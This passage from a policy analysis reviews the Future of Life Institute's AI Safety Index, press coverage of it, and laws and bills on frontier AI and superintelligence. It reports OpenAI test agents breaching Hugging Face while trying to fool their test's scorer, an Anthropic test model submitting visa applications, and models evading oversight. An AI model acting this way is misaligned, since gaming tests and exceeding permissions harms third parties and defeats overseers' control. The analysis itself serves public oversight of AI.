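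The companies' ranking is harder to blame on bias. A panel that wanted to punish the pursuit of superintelligence would presumably have put Anthropic and OpenAI near the bottom, but they came first and second. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark also commended both companies for opposing the use of AI to kill people without meaningful human control. Kachwala notes that Musk supported the Institute early on, but his company xAI failed the latest edition.

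The indicator on the Statement can't have much effect either. With equal weights within its domain, it makes up a sixtieth of the overall grade, so going from an F to an A would add only 0.07 points, far too little to change the top three. But Z.ai ranks above Alibaba by 0.01 points, and its chief executive is the only leader of a graded company who signed the Statement, so the indicator may have decided fifth place.

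The conflict of interest casts more doubt on how low the grades are than on how the developers rank. The Institute could test the objection by dropping the indicator and adding a few reviewers who are sceptical about superintelligence. If the grades barely changed, the objection would be much weaker.

### Is superintelligence the wrong thing to grade?

Some critics accept that AI is powerful but doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to prepare for. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, train its staff and settle who is liable before the system changes patient care. They also see a "growing chasm" between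 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, a sixth of a company's Index grade depends on its readiness for something that may not arrive in the form the Institute expects. The Index would also be overlooking a more useful kind of preparation, building society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of that work falls to governments, hospitals and other organizations that the Index doesn't grade.

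Bommasani and Kapoor both worked on the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, so they aren't opposed to scoring companies as such. The index is useful whether or not superintelligence is near.

The best reply is that slow institutions offer little protection against an accident inside a developer. A company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. Several developers also say they are trying to build superintelligence, so it is reasonable to ask how they would control it, even if one doubts they will succeed. A city can likewise demand a safety plan for a proposed reactor without first deciding whether the company is able to finish it.

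METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but the finding covers well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and his colleagues already see AI doing well. It therefore doesn't settle this dispute.

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, strongly disagrees that AI may cause human extinction but expresses respect for people who sincerely worry about it. It criticizes organizations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. That is a reason to be wary of campaign slogans, but it is a weaker objection to a scorecard that publishes its evidence, because readers can check whether a company really has no framework.

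Mistral's leaders also tend to play down the risks from the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. In its statement to Axios, Mistral argued that its customers can adapt its open models and build in the controls they need. It said that having a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

Mistral has a point about one indicator, whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training. A developer that gives away its model weights can hardly do that. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and the Institute counted open weights in Mistral's favour as support for outside researchers. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, also notes that xAI, which he describes as a closed lab, scored close to DeepSeek,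 which releases its weights.

Readers who reject the premise can leave out the existential safety grade. Judging by the published scores, the companies would stay in the same order, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral would still fail, because its average in the other five domains is at most 0.4. The dispute therefore matters much more for how worried to be about the industry than for which company did best.

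### Does a ranking make the leader look safe?

According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the Index's own reviewers was concerned about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

Buying the safest car protects a driver better than buying another car, but choosing the safest AI developer doesn't protect a customer from loss of control, because a model that escapes from any company endangers everyone. Suppose company A has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and company B has a 10% chance. A can truthfully advertise itself as safer, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 18% if the two are independent, and customers of both companies face that risk. If A's reputation for safety also attracts investment that speeds up the AI race, it could even make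 everyone less safe.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* similarly accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts this branding with Anthropic's attempt to build AI that improves itself. Anthropic was promoting its safeguards while it prepared to sell shares, according to the City AM headline *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

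Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also signed, disputes the idea that being safer than competitors is enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he says he isn't sure what a company should do if it can't stop the race, but he argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. No ranking of competitors measures whether a company is doing that.

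In the Index's defence, it grades companies on absolute scales as well as ranking them. The leader therefore got only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, which are hard grades to advertise. Anthropic didn't reply to Reuters after coming first in December 2025, which suggests it wasn't eager to exploit the result. The MisAnthropic Statement criticizes Anthropic's branding in general and doesn't mention the Index.

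A reputation for safety can also harm a developer. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could lead to heightened scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. This is only modest evidence, since companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings.

Assessments are also supposed to improve behaviour by comparing companies. When the Future of Life Institute launched the Index, Bengio said that such work could encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. A competitor's better grade puts little pressure on a company unless someone publishes the grades side by side.

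The reviewer is still right that the overall grade lets good disclosure make up for the lack of a plan to control superintelligence. The Institute could stop publishing an overall grade, or give the existential safety grade the same prominence. Readers would then see how little separates the top three developers on the largest risk, where they received a D+, a D+ and a D.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

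Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that she wants more attention to harm from current AI, including ordinary chatbot errors. The article adds that people have already used Claude to commit fraud and steal Mexican government data. Work on superintelligence leaves safety teams and regulators less time for problems like these.

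This criticism fits SaferAI's study better than it fits the Index, because SaferAI concentrates on catastrophic risks. The Index has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety, although the two domains count equally. However, until 2026 the current harms domain consisted of four benchmarks and three technical or privacy measures, so a company could do well on all of them while its products were hurting people.

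The July 2026 edition added two indicators. One covers publicly reported incidents that caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. The other covers military work and the rules a company sets for it.

Reviewers could now consider evidence such as a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards before the suicide of Adam Raine, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. They criticized Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

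Sabina Nong, who led the Institute's collection of evidence, told Krishan that the flaw in Anthropic's red lines was that they prohibit certain uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, but not certain results. Claude could therefore make a fatal mistake in choosing a target without anyone breaking the rules.

The new indicators don't seem to have lowered the leading companies' grades for current harms. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C- and Google DeepMind a C. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind another C. Better benchmark results may have outweighed the incidents, or reviewers may have given the incidents little weight. One reviewer still called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute agrees, and lists psychosis linked to AI and effects on education and the environment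 among the harms that are difficult to measure or compare.

The best answer to Khlaaf is that many of the same measures help with both kinds of harm. A company that reports incidents, protects whistleblowers and gives outsiders time to test its models is more likely to notice both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that evades its monitors. This answer is incomplete because research on controlling superintelligence does little for someone a chatbot is harming now.

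### What the headlines left out

Journalists have mostly reported the grades accurately, but headlines often misstated what the Index measured. The Independent promised in its headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, but the panel had graded companies' practices, and a low grade may reflect only a lack of disclosure.

In the press release for the same edition, Cumming wrote that companies fell far short of "emerging global standards". The Reuters story kept the phrase, but its headline dropped "emerging", which made it sound as if the companies were failing standards already agreed on worldwide. In July 2026, the public radio program Here & Now called the Index a "third-party review" in its summary of *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That description is fair if it means that outsiders did the review, but a listener might think they inspected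 the companies from within.

Many outlets led with the top-scoring company. Voronoi's *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report* leaves Anthropic's C+ out of its title, and Jain (2025) opened a story for investors with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the list. United Nations University's *AI safety alert tech giants fail crucial safety test* called Anthropic the "lone bright spot" of the first edition, in which it got a C. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* did better because its full headline adds that no company earned more than a C+.

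Krishan's article is careful but loses some details. He writes that none of the nine companies runs human uplift trials, but the Institute found only that none had run them on the models it assessed. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model. Krishan also repeats the Institute's misleading statement about a C- on existential safety.

The Institute encourages some of this itself. In a July 2025 headline, it described Google DeepMind as falling behind OpenAI, although Google DeepMind's score had also risen, but more slowly. Tegmark told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the purpose "is not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. That is hard to reconcile with the Institute's stated aim of putting reputational pressure on companies, and the magazine described the grades as "lousy" in its headline.

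Few headlines identify who published the grades. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) calls the Institute a think tank, which is accurate but leaves out its campaign for a ban. Axios told its readers in one sentence that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

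## Are governments making safety assessments compulsory?

Governments have made some parts of a safety assessment compulsory. The European Union now requires the largest developers to test their models and report serious incidents, and California requires them to publish a safety framework. New York's rules start in January 2027. Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks, with independent audits compulsory from 2028. The US federal government still relies on companies' promises.

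### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on regulating the most advanced models by requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The laws differ more in who reads the results and how large the penalties are.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
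| Who must comply | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two limits |
| Documents | A framework and a report on each model, for the regulator; public summaries only where needed to manage risk | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and confidential summaries of the risk from internal use | A public framework |
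| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
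| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European rules are the strictest. A developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can test models itself, and it can restrict them or order developers to withdraw them from the European market, a power that neither California nor New York gives a regulator.

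An unusual strength of California's law is that large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't see these summaries, but companies must still tell the state about models they may never release.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it among three enacted state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Audits under SB 315 will check compliance with the law's rules on frameworks. If a company's framework promises tests before internal use, for example, an auditor could compare the date of the tests with the date staff first used the model, without having to judge the quality of the tests.

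For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe but only $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of revenue. The company could pay the Californian fine many times over with little effect on its finances, so California's law probably works mainly through publicity and the threat of an investigation.

### The White House's unpublished framework

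The US federal government has chosen a voluntary system, and much of it is secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified tests by the National Security Agency and a period of government review before a model's release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order also disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

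Officials presented the resulting framework to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it largely from leaks, which Nolan (2026) collected for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release if the model is closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so it would not cover releases by Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are among those that worry Washington most.

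During the review, a developer would reportedly have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This matters for superintelligence because few other rules restrict internal use. But officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, and by then a company's researchers may have been using the model for months.

On 9 September, 28 organizations asked the president to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The signatories include the Center for American Progress, on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, on the right. The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model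 to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the definition of which models qualify.

In a second letter a week later, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, signed the letter, so it is also lobbying to make outside assessments legally required.

### The Super Intelligence Force

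On 29 September Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

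The same applies to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is also building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

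The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: the security of computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last could include loss of control. But according to a White House account, the October meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

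In early December the six companies accepted dates for the promises they had made in the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

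These promises remain voluntary, although Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index have accepted them. One is xAI, which failed the Index and had no known outside testers for its flagship model, so hiring any competent auditor would be a real change for the company. Anthropic may already qualify through the evaluators it named in October.

The deadline is for hiring an auditor, not finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review of its paperwork. The contracts will be more informative than the hiring announcements, particularly about whether the auditor can choose what to examine and publish its findings.

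### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would turn AI developers' safety promises into legal duties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
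|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, which must approve each release | The government, if a model is dangerous |
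| Federal safety standards | Binding | A licence for each advanced model | None that bind |
| Limits on automated AI research | Yes | No direct limit | No direct limit |

The Index panel worried that private testers depend on developers for their income. Government evaluators don't, but the government would have to recruit people whom developers pay extremely well, and a president could press its evaluators to be lenient with a favoured company. Private verifiers may find staff more easily. Under the SAFE AI Act, testing would come before internal use, so the public release date would matter much less.

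Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of AI progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

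A limit on growth in capabilities would be hard to enforce. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR got estimates of the speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. A company accused of exceeding a legal limit of 1.5 times could find a respectable method that gave an estimate below it. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but AI systems that find more efficient algorithms would speed up progress without using more of it. The oversight requirement may therefore be the most practical of the three. An inspector can check whether a person approved each major training run, but it is harder to check whether that person understood what they were approving.

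Timing is the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR is right that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before, the company would make about three years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she describes it as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" while leaving room for states to set their own safeguards. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly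 have to start again in the next one.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The lawyer Charlie Bullock called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan's revised version would instead leave stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

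A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring its own audits could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

### Why Chinese developers publish less

China also requires safety checks, but companies report to the state rather than the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of these questions. Most of the risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of privacy.

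China's regulator can refuse to register a service, so in this respect Chinese developers face a stronger check than American ones. But outsiders learn only that a service has passed. The law doesn't require the company to publish a document explaining when it would stop development, so an assessor that relies on public evidence will find very little.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, warns that AI might in the future acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control. This is closer to the usual fears about superintelligence than anything in California's law. However, the framework is guidance, with no fines and no requirement for individual companies to publish thresholds or plans.

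China's legal system therefore puts little pressure on companies to publish frameworks, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Z.ai could still publish the one it promised in Seoul. Europe's system is also less public than it may appear, because developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. If California didn't require American companies to publish and they had no habit of doing so, assessors might know as little about them as they do about Chinese companies.

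### Which rules reach superintelligence?

None of the European or state laws sets a rule specifically for superintelligence. They reach it, if at all, through loss of control.

The EU Code comes closest, because it names loss of control as a systemic risk without requiring a minimum number of deaths. But the AI Office can withdraw only models that are on the European market. It probably couldn't withdraw a superintelligent system that a company built in California and used only for its own research, which is the case where withdrawal would matter most.

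California's law covers internal use by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. But the duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

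The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the law leaves to companies' judgement. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody was reported hurt, so the breach wouldn't count as loss of control under the law. It might count as deception, because the agents had looked for ways to fool the program scoring their test. OpenAI would first have to decide whether the test was designed to provoke such behaviour and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company that decides in good faith that there was no such increase can report nothing.

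The New York and Illinois laws also centre on frameworks and incident reports. These documents can reveal that a company is unprepared for superintelligence, but the laws don't stop the company from building one.

Two other bills in Congress deal with the subject more directly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department evaluate whether AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence. The options for preventing or managing superintelligence would include nationalization. The bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, based on test results about scheming, self-replication and automated AI development. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*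 praises the senators for taking superintelligence seriously.

Both bills would mainly produce information. Of all these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would slow progress toward superintelligence the most, because it combines tests before internal use with limits on how fast a company may advance.

### Fines for breaking a framework the company wrote itself

SB 53 allows fines for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. This makes their promises legally enforceable, but also gives them a reason to promise less.

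Suppose two companies use the same safeguards, which block 98% of dangerous requests. Company A promises in its framework to block 99%, while Company B promises "appropriate measures". Under SB 53, A has broken the law and B hasn't, although their customers and the public face the same risk. A's lawyers will advise it to adopt B's wording, which the law allows if A publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change.

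There are early signs of the problem, though none proves that the law caused it. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written separate documents for their legal duties and kept their better-known frameworks as voluntary policies. The reason may just be administrative, because a regulator needs a document organized around the law. But the separation could also let a company break its most demanding promises without being fined, as long as it keeps the more modest ones in the legal document.

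SB 53 gives some protection against this. A framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use, so a company can't leave out the difficult ones. The company also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in the framework or elsewhere. Neither rule requires a threshold to be strict or a safeguard to work.

Audits don't solve the problem either, because an auditor in Illinois who compares a company's conduct with its framework will find fewer violations if the framework is vague. SaferAI's scoring rewards firm, measurable promises, but a better score from a French nonprofit is a weak incentive for a company that expects a fine for breaking them.

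Larger fines would give companies more reason to follow their safety frameworks, but also more reason to weaken them. A company facing a $1 million fine might not bother to do either. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue gives it a strong reason to do one or the other, and rewriting a sentence in the framework is much cheaper than improving a safeguard. The EU reduces the risk that companies will weaken their frameworks by letting the AI Office judge whether a company's measures are adequate, as well as whether the company followed them.

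The more reliable solution is for the government to set the minimum itself, as the SAFE AI Act would. A company could then promise more than the law requires, but it couldn't lower the legal standard by editing its own document. Regulators would have to know what a sensible minimum is, and nobody yet knows that for controlling superintelligence. They could still set one for simpler matters, such as requiring companies to test a model before staff use it and to name someone who can stop a release.
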